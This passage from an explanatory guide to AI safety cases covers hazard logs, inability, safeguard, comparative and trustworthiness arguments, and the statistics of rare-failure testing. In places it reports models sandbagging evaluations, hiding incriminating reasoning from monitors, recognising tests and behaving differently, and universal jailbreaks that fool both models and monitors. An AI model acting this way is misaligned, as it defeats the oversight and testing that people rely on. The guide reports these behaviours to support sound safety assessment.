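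The paper also finds that hazards are treated inconsistently. Clymer and colleagues, for example, focus on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask how this applies to a model whose developers specified its goal wrongly. Safety engineers would log the faulty goal as a hazard from the start, but under a catastrophe threshold it is unclear whether the fault counts as a hazard before it could cause damage on that scale.

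Their alternative starts from named hazardous events, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. For each event, the developer must show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards. In the weapons example, the developer cannot remove all the dangerous knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Some requests still get through, so it also trains the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including the risk that human feedback makes the model flatter its users. The example shows the order of the work clearly, but it doesn't estimate how much each measure reduces the risk, which a real safety case would need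 to do.

The criticism is partly too broad. Clymer and colleagues look for failures in each subsystem and then in the interactions between subsystems, which is a form of hazard analysis. The debate sketch relies on how the developer trains the model, and that training continues during use. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the work they criticise mentions earlier stages. But they are right about the emphasis. Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions, and add only that a developer could adapt their framework to training decisions.

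Frontier developers can reasonably reply that they learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training, whereas an aircraft designer can calculate the load on a wing before anyone builds it. Buhl and colleagues note that harm is hard to predict because these models' workings are opaque and their uses are open-ended. OpenAI likewise points to "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability.

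This reply justifies expecting the first hazard log to be incomplete and reopening it during and after training, but not waiting to start it. Some of the most useful measures are available only early on, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data or isolating the computers on which the model trains. Tests on the finished model will still have to count for more than they do in aviation, because nobody can yet calculate a model's behaviour from its design. A developer that has filtered its data must still check whether the model learned the dangerous material some other way.

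OpenAI has moved towards the critics' position. Its September 2026 guidelines apply to training, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, arranges safeguards by stage: research, internal use and public release.

The clinic company cannot see how its provider trained the model, but it can consider hazards early in the design of its own product. Before they have any drafts to test, the engineers choose which records the assistant can read and how the approval screen looks. If they consider H2 at that point, they can design the screen with the patient's message at the top.

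### What the BIG argument adds

The main claim for the clinic assistant is about the average risk across all patients, which can hide an unfair distribution of that risk. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 messages in a quarter come from people who write English as a second language. Three of these end in a dangerous failure, as do three of the other 5,700. The total of six is within the limit, but messages from the smaller group are 19 times as likely to end in a dangerous failure.

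*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, offers a structure that can include a problem like this. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case addresses safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and makes the trade-offs between them explicit. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts so that a reader can trace one to another. A grounded case follows established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to risk. The structure is meant for narrow tools as well as frontier models, with particular emphasis on new hazardous behaviours that come with advanced capabilities.

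This breadth is compatible with what Fearnley and Habli say about concept creep (Habli co-wrote both papers). A safety case can discuss fairness under a claim of its own without relabelling every unfair outcome as a safety hazard.

The clinic company therefore makes a second claim, that the failure rate among patients who write English as a second language is below a set limit. Until it has evidence for that claim, the company could withhold drafts for these patients' messages and let clinicians write the replies, but the patients might then wait longer for an answer. Checking the failure rate also requires outside clinicians to read private messages. The company should record both drawbacks in the safety case so that the clinics know about them when they decide whether to accept the risk.

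## Which safety argument to make first

Once an organisation has rated its hazards and written its main claim, it has to argue that each hazard is under control. The *inability argument* is that the system could not cause the harm. The *safeguard argument* is that it could, but measures around the model keep misuse or error at an acceptable level. The *comparative argument* is that the system is no more dangerous than an alternative people already accept, such as an earlier model or a human process. The *trustworthiness argument* is that the model could cause the harm but would not. A developer that is unsure it can trust its model can also argue that monitoring, isolation and limits on the model's actions would stop the model from causing a disaster even if it tried.

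| Argument | Evidence it needs | Relative cost | Who can make it | Premise that usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Failed attempts to make the model do the dangerous task; for a product, a hard limit in the design | Lowest | For a model, whoever can train it further; for a product, whoever sets its permissions | The testers brought out everything the model can do |
| Comparative | The same tests on the system and the alternative, and a safety record for the alternative | Low if the record exists, otherwise high | Anyone who can run both | The alternative was safe enough, and people will use the new system in the same way |
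| Safeguard | Skilled attacks on the safeguards, an estimate of the remaining harm, and monitoring in use | High, and it continues after release | Whoever controls access to the system | The safeguards will hold against new attacks |
| Trustworthiness | Tests of behaviour in many situations, and study of the model's training and internals | Highest | Mainly the model's developer | The model behaves in use as it does in tests |

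The ranking of arguments by effort is rough. It is partly based on Clymer and colleagues, who judged in 2024 that a frontier developer could run the tests for an inability argument without new research, but might need some research to understand the assumptions behind the tests. They expected a cautious trustworthiness argument about an advanced model to require fundamental research advances.

### The cyber inability template

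The *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, shows how an inability argument gets from a broad claim about cyberattacks to a test score. Slightly simplified, the chain runs:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It poses none through familiar kinds of attack and none through new kinds.
3. For familiar attacks, it cannot help anyone carry out the easiest threat scenarios. In one of these, a person without technical expertise uses the model to reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
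4. It scores below a pass mark on two sets of practice hacking problems, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them.
5. It stays below the pass mark in each relevant test set-up, such as working alone, working under a human overseer, or helping a person.
6. The recorded scores are correct, and the testers got the best out of the model.

Step 2 covers every possible attack, but nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. For new kinds of attack, the template relies on watching for them after release, revising the safety case if one appears, and taking the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that the template here attaches evidence straight to a claim, with no argument in between. The developer still has to explain why it would notice and react before the damage became unacceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines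 a version in which the developer has at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline. Three lower claims jointly support that limit, and if the limit fails, the main claim eventually fails too. So even this inability argument depends partly on a safeguard that a developer loses by publishing the model's parameters.

A threat scenario in step 3 combines an attacker, a method and a target. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advises companies to add the flaws exploited, the stages of the attack and the likely impact, and to look for the bottlenecks where AI would help most. The template concentrates on the easiest scenarios because a model that cannot help with a simple attack probably cannot help with a difficult one. This assumption is reasonable for people but less secure for AI models, which can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed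 at tasks they find hard.

The practice problems in step 4 are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They are simple to grade, because the player either finds the string or does not. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how beginners and apprentices do on the same problems with only an internet search, but volunteers in a study may try less hard than real attackers. A developer eager to release its model might also choose problems on which the model does badly, so the template recommends that outsiders review the choice. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, has published a framework that covers advanced cyber threats, but the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) still describes setting and evaluating the thresholds as challenging.

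Step 6 is usually the weakest, because a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the skill. Under the strictest standard, testers give the model tools such as a web browser, keep rewriting its instructions, and train it further on examples of the task. They stop only when no known technique seems likely to bring a large improvement. If the scenario involves a beginner, less effort is enough, because a beginner could not do all this. A hostile state might do more, for example by training the model on a private collection of software flaws.

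The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can underperform in tests without being detected when testers push it to evade monitoring. OpenAI has not found that Astra does this without being pushed, but developers can no longer dismiss sandbagging by saying that models are incapable of it.

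### Why rising capability ends the argument

The inability argument takes the least work. If a model could not help an attacker even with its refusals removed, the developer does not have to show that its filters work, that it knows who its users are, or that the model is well-behaved. Buhl and colleagues also chose this argument for their sketch of an early frontier safety case, which lists capability "red lines" that the model has not crossed.

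The argument needs a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task, which show how far the model is from being able to do the real one. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* explains why confidence falls as the margin shrinks. Slightly unrealistic practice problems or a pass mark set slightly too high hardly matter when scores are far below the pass mark, but either error could reverse the conclusion when scores are close to it.

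The skills that make a model useful overlap with those that make it dangerous, so better testing cannot preserve the margin. A model that can find and fix flaws in a company's software has much of what it needs to attack that software. The margin can also shrink quickly. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months later.

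By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer address concerns about cyberattacks by arguing that their strongest models were incapable of them. OpenAI's March *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with protections for "High" cyber capability. The July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the High level to all three models in the family, including the most cost-efficient. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

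In April, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for the kind of test the template uses. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag problems that the template names as a possible source. The model solved every challenge in all ten attempts, and Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative". In outside tests, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert over ten hours, but it failed on a simulation of industrial control systems. Anthropic gave access only to vetted partners.

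Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who think Anthropic exaggerated. Some of them point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That would suggest that GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, needs an argument other than inability.

The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability may fail for one hazard and still hold for another. OpenAI places all three GPT-5.6 models below its High level for AI self-improvement. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview could not give decisive help with new kinds of biological weapon, because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at judging which plans were feasible. Anthropic also concluded that the model could not automate AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Because the model had done so well on tasks with clear scores, Anthropic based this judgement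 mainly on the experience of staff who used it every day.

Developers can also abandon the argument before any test refutes it. OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to the reasoning version of GPT-5 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

### What a safeguard argument has to show

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a safeguard argument for an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Its safeguards include trained refusals, identity checks, filters on inputs and outputs, account bans, and rewards for people who report ways around them. The main claim is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. Its main premises are:

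- The assistant could exceed the limit only by helping novices along one known path to harm.
- The developer's estimate of the harm along that path errs on the high side, and it is below the limit.
- If the estimate rises towards the limit, the developer can bring it down within a month.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as people can use the assistant.

To support the second premise, the developer pays a red team to extract answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each member takes. It then converts those times into harm. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time *t* on it, and let *f*(*t*) describe how much time attackers are willing to spend. If there are *a* attempts a year and each success does damage *D*, the expected yearly harm is

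*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates this once for a world with the protected assistant and once for a world without it, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. Safeguards reduce *p*(*t*) by slowing attackers down. Suppose they add 40 days to work that would take an attacker 60 days with an unprotected assistant. After 100 days, the attacker is only as likely to succeed as they would have been after 60 days without the safeguards, and some attackers will have given up by then.

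The premise most likely to fail is that the developer can react in time. After release, far more people look for weaknesses than a developer could hire for a red team, and one of them may publish a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that gets the model to answer any request. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, the risk crossed the limit three months after such a discovery, so a one-month response was fast enough. This result depends on attackers needing weeks or months of help from the model. If a few requests or a few days were enough, the developer would probably be too late, and Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues leave that problem open. They also describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many of them from expert judgement.

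Safeguard arguments are expensive because the red team has to keep working for as long as the assistant is in use, and each argument covers only one set of protections. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of a single new model, released this way because of the model's powerful capabilities. A safeguard argument for one configuration would not automatically cover the other.

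An organisation that builds on an upstream model can make a smaller argument of the same kind about its own filters, permissions and human checks. For instance, a clinic that relies on clinicians to catch bad drafts has to show that they do catch them.

A safeguard argument may still contain an inability argument. In the misuse example, part of the reason for dismissing the danger of rare misbehaviour by the assistant itself is that the assistant could not cause large-scale harm on its own. A developer could hardly rely on that premise for cyberattacks by GPT-6 Astra, so it would also need an argument about what the model would do without a malicious user.

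### Comparison and trustworthiness

A comparative argument has three premises: people have good reason to accept the alternative, the new system is no worse in any respect that affects the hazard, and people will use both under similar conditions and protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how such an argument can save work. Anthropic found the model no more capable overall than Fable 5, and judged that its chemical and biological risk was no higher than that of Mythos 5. It therefore kept the protections it used for an earlier Opus model. For models that do not advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, if the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

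However, the comparison does not cover the whole release. Opus 5 has the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that it lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic had to justify this difference separately. It argued that the change supports defensive work and that the model still blocks searches of compiled software, a method attackers use more often.

The result also depends on which alternative the model is compared with. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, but its alignment risk (the risk from the model's own misbehaviour), though very low, is higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. A company that replaces Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 therefore cannot rely only on the comparison with Anthropic's strongest models and needs to compare Sonnet 5 with the model it already uses.

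Any doubt about the alternative also carries over to a comparative case. Anthropic's assessment of alignment risk in Opus 5 relied partly on its earlier assessment of Fable 5. In its later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. After news like that, a developer should reopen every case that started from the older assessment.

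For ordinary products, the alternative to an AI system is often a human process that nobody has measured. Lee and colleagues note that developers often compare AI systems with human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. "No worse than our staff" is a weak claim if nobody knows how often the staff make mistakes. The two clinics in the earlier example avoided this problem by reviewing old messages first. Deciding how many cases such a comparison needs is a statistical question.

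A trustworthiness argument requires the developer to keep the model's parameters secure, since a thief could retrain the model to behave differently. The developer also has to show that the model behaves well wherever testers can judge its behaviour reliably, and that it will continue to behave well in use. The last premise is the hardest to support, and Clymer and colleagues give several ways it could fail. A model might behave well only until it had a real opportunity to cause harm, it might learn to please its graders, or it might have a fault so rare that no test triggers it.

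A better-behaved model may still pose more risk if its failures are fewer but more damaging. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice.

In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI also found that it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. The scores improved, but reading the model's reasoning, one of the main ways to check them, became less reliable. A small company that rents such a model cannot resolve this, so its safety case should not depend on the model's tendency to behave well.

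### The order of work

A hypothetical company of twelve people sells charities an assistant that reads emailed invoices and prepares the payments. Its first safety argument should address the gravest hazard, that the assistant sends a charity's money to a fraudster. If the company cannot make a sound argument about that hazard, it cannot release the product as designed, and any time it spent on misspelt payment references was wasted. A rough ranking of hazards is enough to start with. In a report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says its estimates of harm from weapons scenarios are highly uncertain but useful for deciding which scenarios to prioritise.

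The next step is to see whether the company can remove the capability or permission that makes the hazard possible. It could let the assistant pay only accounts on a list that the charity's treasurer controls, with the bank enforcing the list. This is better than testing whether the assistant recognises fake invoices, because the company would need to repeat those tests for every new trick and every update to the upstream model. A reviewer can check the payment restriction in minutes. The restriction gives the company an inability argument about the whole system, even though the company knows little about the model inside it. It also makes payments less convenient, since the treasurer has to approve each new supplier.

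Removing a capability from the model itself gives weaker assurance. Anthropic did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks, and the model is well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes this weakness partly to Anthropic having avoided relevant training. Yet Opus 5 is better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic attributes to general gains in capability.

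For any hazard that remains, the company should choose the sound argument that needs the least work. It can consider inability first, then comparison, safeguards and trustworthiness, and spend a day trying to refute each argument before building it. This works especially well for inability, because the argument fails if the model does the dangerous task even once. An engineer who gets the model to do it in an afternoon may save the company months of work on an argument that would have failed.

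The list of accounts does not stop a genuine supplier from sending the same invoice twice or adding a zero to the amount. An inability argument would not work here, since the assistant has to be able to pay suppliers. The charities do not know how much money they lose to such errors now, so a comparison with their current bookkeeping would be hard to make. The company therefore chooses a safeguard argument. Its software compares each invoice with earlier ones and sends anything unusual to the treasurer. The company should then test the weakest premise of the whole case before it refines the others.

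### Finding the weakest premise

Suppose the main claim is that no charity loses more than £1,000 a year through payments the assistant prepares. It rests on three premises, all of which must be true. The team writes down how confident it is in each.

| Premise | Present evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A. The bank blocks every payment to an account that is not on the list | An engineer checked the settings and tried to get around them | 0.99 |
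| B. The treasurer adds only genuine accounts to the list | A written rule to telephone each supplier first | 0.95 |
| C. The invoice checks keep losses to listed suppliers below £1,000 | A small test on made-up invoices | 0.70 |

If the premises are independent, the team multiplies the figures:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.66.

The case is much less convincing than either of its two best premises. If a larger test on real invoices raised C to 0.90, the total would rise to about 0.85. If the team instead improved the treasurer's procedure and raised B to 0.99, the total would reach only about 0.69. Even if A and B were certain, the total could not exceed 0.70.

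C matters most because it has the most room for improvement, but the team should also consider how long each improvement would take. If raising C would take a year and raising B would take an afternoon, it makes sense to raise B first, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a strong case.

These figures are judgements, and sensible people might disagree about them. The *Safety case template for frontier AI* treats each claim as true or false, and proposes probabilities only as a subject for further research. But the team does not need precise figures to decide what to test, because C would remain the weakest premise even if each figure were wrong by 0.1 in either direction.

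The premises are not independent if one event could make several of them false. A fraudster who took over the treasurer's email account, for example, might add a false supplier to the list and also approve inflated invoices, making both B and C false. The team could then no longer simply multiply the probabilities, but the error here would be small. The probability that all three premises are true cannot be above 0.70, the confidence in C alone. It also cannot be below 0.64, because the premises' chances of being false are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30, which add up to 0.36.

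A shared cause of failure does far more damage when safeguards are supposed to back each other up. If two filters each miss 1 in 100 fake invoices and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same fake about once in 10,000. If the same fakes fool both filters, the pair still misses 1 in 100, and the second filter adds nothing. Clymer and colleagues describe this danger for AI monitors trained on similar data, and for a jailbreak that misleads a model and its monitors at once. They suggest training the monitors on different data and measuring whether their mistakes still coincide. A company that uses one upstream model both to prepare payments and to check them should assume the mistakes overlap until it has measured how often they do.

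When the team finds a shared cause, it can turn it into a separate premise, such as "nobody else can use the treasurer's account", and then judge B and C assuming that premise is true. The new premise may be the weakest of all, and requiring a second person to approve changes to the list might be the easiest way to stop the case from depending on it.

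## How much evidence a claim needs

The weakest premise in the invoice example had a confidence of only 0.70 because it rested on a small test. The size of the test a claim needs depends mainly on how rare the claim says failures are. A team can show in an afternoon that an assistant gets fewer than 1 in 20 cases wrong. To show that it gets fewer than 1 in 10,000 wrong, the team would need about 30,000 test cases with no failures.

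### What a clean test can show

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and a team tries it on *n* cases drawn independently from real use. Each trial goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants to rule out any failure rate so high that a clean result would have been a fluke. By convention, a fluke is something with less than a 5% chance of happening, so the team sets

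(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials with no failures. Drug companies use the same "rule of three" to meet regulatory requirements on side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A system with a failure rate above the limit would pass all *n* trials less than one time in 20. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/*n*.

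The clinic company can apply the rule to H2, the hazard that a reply fails to send a patient with emergency symptoms for urgent help. To show that this happens in fewer than 1% of emergency messages, the company needs 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the company needs 473 in total.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | True rate that gives an 80% chance of no failures |
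|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 1 in 265 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1 in 1,340 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 1 in 13,400 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 1 in 134,000 |

The last column matters for planning. A system that only just meets the claim will almost certainly fail a test that allows no failures. A company that expects its system to be twice as good as the claim requires should plan a larger test that tolerates a few failures.

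The organisation should also set the number of trials before it starts. If it plans 299 trials and extends the test to 473 only when one of them fails, a system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the engineers change the assistant because of a failure, the count starts again with new messages.

Testing emergency messages separately greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Clinic staff think that 1 message in 200 mentions an emergency symptom, so a 1% failure rate among those messages means 1 failure in 20,000 messages overall. Showing the same thing with ordinary messages would take about 60,000 clean trials. However, the two clinics receive only about 30 emergency messages a quarter, so collecting 299 would take two and a half years. The company will have to ask other clinics for old messages or invent some, and invented messages are weaker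 evidence.

A popular product can fail many times even after passing a large test. If 10,000 trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or about 300 failures in a million uses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used test suites and found that the largest had 2,100 prompts, fewer than the table requires for a 0.1% failure rate. If the true rate of a harm were 1 in 100,000, a test with 100,000 prompts would have a 37% chance of missing it. Claims about very rare catastrophes therefore need other support, such as a limit in the system's design.

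Separate tests of two safeguards also support a weaker claim about the pair than people expect. Suppose one filter catches all of 1,000 fake invoices and a second filter catches all of another 1,000. Each filter's miss rate has an upper limit of 0.3%, and multiplying the two limits suggests that both filters miss the same fake at most 9 times in a million, but this assumes their mistakes are independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that does not need this assumption. The two filters cannot fail together more often than either one fails, so the company can count the two tests as 2,000 trials of the pair. The limit is then 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is more than 100 times higher than the limit from multiplying.

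### Why the true limit is often higher

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. If the clinic company writes 30 emergency messages in ten versions each, it has 300 results but much less evidence than 300 independent trials would give, because a model that handles one version of a message will probably handle the others. A common correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each message and *ρ* measures how similar the results are across versions of the same message. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. Kaur calls this correction rough. A larger organisation could instead fit a statistical model that estimates how hard each test item is. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) favour this approach in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical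 Models*.

The team also has to choose the right unit to count. In a test described in its Claude 2 report, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four of the prompts drew a harmful response. Kaur points out that readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response, although responses are what users receive. In nine public safety disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

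A result is also only as reliable as the person or program that checks it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects in a trial before drawing conclusions from their absence. If the clinic's checkers notice only 80% of dangerous replies, the company needs about 375 clean trials to support the 1% claim.

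Unrepresentative tests are a more serious problem, because a larger sample does not fix them. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. A clean result on one kind of prompt does not limit how often the system might fail on another kind, unless the team has reason to think the system treats them alike. The benchmarks might still resemble the messages that attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

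Attackers break the rule in another way, because they don't choose their messages at random. A fraudster who finds one style of fake invoice that gets through will send it to every charity. Attackers can also repeat a request, and a test that samples one answer per request can understate that risk and miss differences between models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models without a jailbreak. When the models answered each request once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

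Angell and colleagues also offer a way to measure such rare failures with fewer samples. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it produces harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it suits a developer or a company with an open-weight model, but not the clinic company.

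Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them questions to measure how well they could tell the two apart. Each model's score was roughly the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones.

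These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the question on its own. There are signs that some models do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal traces of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

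The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model took covert actions. A model that does not mention being tested may still be affected. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models trained on documents about test design scored as safer without ever mentioning that they were being tested.

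The effect on the bound could be large. Suppose the clinic's model recognises 90% of the test messages and takes extra care with them. Only the other 30 or so of the 299 trials would then be evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and 30 clean trials give an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate. In an extreme case, the test may be worthless. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was so aware of being evaluated. The clinic company can reduce the problem by testing with real past messages in the same format as live ones, and by checking later whether the failure rate in use matches the rate in the test.

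### A comparison with human reviewers

When nobody knows the right answers, a team cannot count failures. Lee and colleagues describe this problem in a government process for evaluating tenders. Two people normally score each supplier's bid independently and settle any differences by discussion or with a third person's help. In a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. The model received the bid, the policy documents and the scoring rules. The team did not train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

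The safety case makes a comparative argument, that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. It defines the added risk as

Δ*R* = *R*(AI and human) − *R*(two humans).

The team created 200 synthetic tenders from historical scoring rules and had human-human and AI-human pairs assess them under the same protocol. The human-human pairs were inconsistent in 3.0% of their assessments on average and the AI-human pairs in 2.8%, a difference of −0.2 percentage points. The team reported with 95% confidence that this result was within the 5% tolerance it had set. It concluded that the government can safely adopt the AI reviewer alongside the existing process or as a partial replacement for it, while continuing to monitor agreement and fairness.

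It is unclear what the study's 5% tolerance applies to. The study compares it with Δ, but Δ is the difference between the two processes' inconsistency rates (−0.2 points) in the comparative argument and the new process's own rate (2.8%) in the statistical evidence. If the tolerance applies to the difference, the inconsistency rate could rise from 3% to 8% and the new process would still count as no worse. An office that evaluates 1,000 tenders a year would then evaluate 50 more of them inconsistently. If the tolerance applies to the rate itself, the new process could reach 5%, two-thirds more than the human rate, so a rate below 5% does not show that the new process is at least as reliable as the old one.

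The sample suits only a generous tolerance. Suppose for simplicity that the measure is an ordinary error rate and that both processes truly have a rate of 3%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the number of cases in each group is about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / *d*²,

where *d* is the tolerance. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With a tolerance of 5 points, about 144 cases are enough. With a tolerance of 1 point, the team needs roughly 3,600. It might need fewer if both pairs assess the same tenders and tend to stumble over the same ones.

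Treating the reported 2.8% as an ordinary error rate is a simplification, because 2.8% of 200 cases is 5.6, which is not a whole number. The figure must be an average of some finer measure, and its margin of error depends on how much that measure varies between tenders. If it were a simple count, even 5 inconsistent cases out of 200 would give an upper limit of 5.2%, slightly above the tolerance.

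A larger sample would not address the main weakness, which is that agreement is a poor measure of correctness, since two reviewers can agree on the wrong supplier. The remaining human reviewer also sees the system's assessment and reasons and may be swayed by them, so agreement could rise in use while the second opinion becomes less valuable. And one model reviewing every tender could make the same mistake in all of them, whereas different people would probably make different mistakes.

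The team could get stronger evidence by planting known faults in the tenders, such as a missing insurance certificate or a total that does not add up, and counting how many each pair finds. It would then have known answers to check against for at least part of the job. It should also choose the tolerance by asking how many extra bad decisions the government would accept, before working out the sample size.

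### Kinds of evidence, by cost and strength

The table starts with the kind of evidence that is usually cheapest. The costs are rough and assume a small product.

| Evidence | Usual cost | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design limits on permissions | Hours or days | Highest, for the failures they rule out | They do not cover mistakes within the permitted actions, and someone may change the settings |
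| Targeted tests | Days or weeks | Good for ordinary failures down to about 1 in 1,000 | The cases may not resemble real use |
| Expert attack | Weeks, repeated after changes | High when it succeeds; otherwise it depends on the attackers' skill | Someone more skilled or more patient may come along later |
| User trials | Weeks or months | Good for mistakes that people and the system make together | Few participants, who know someone is watching |
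| Field data | Months, and only after release | Highest for ordinary use | The first failures harm real people, and many may go unnoticed |
| Outside evaluation | Often the highest | Makes any of the others more credible | The evaluators may have little time or access |

Design limits are both the cheapest and the strongest kind of evidence. The strength of the other kinds depends on the claim. For example, field data from a year of honest use is excellent evidence about careless mistakes, but it provides almost no evidence about what a determined fraudster could do.

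An expert attacker who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, because the messages are not independent. One such attempt can still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since 0.10/0.90 = 1/9. If the attack also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, a failed attempt reduces the odds by only a third, since 0.10/0.15 = 2/3. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how well the attack distinguishes unsafe systems from acceptable ones, not just on how often it succeeds.

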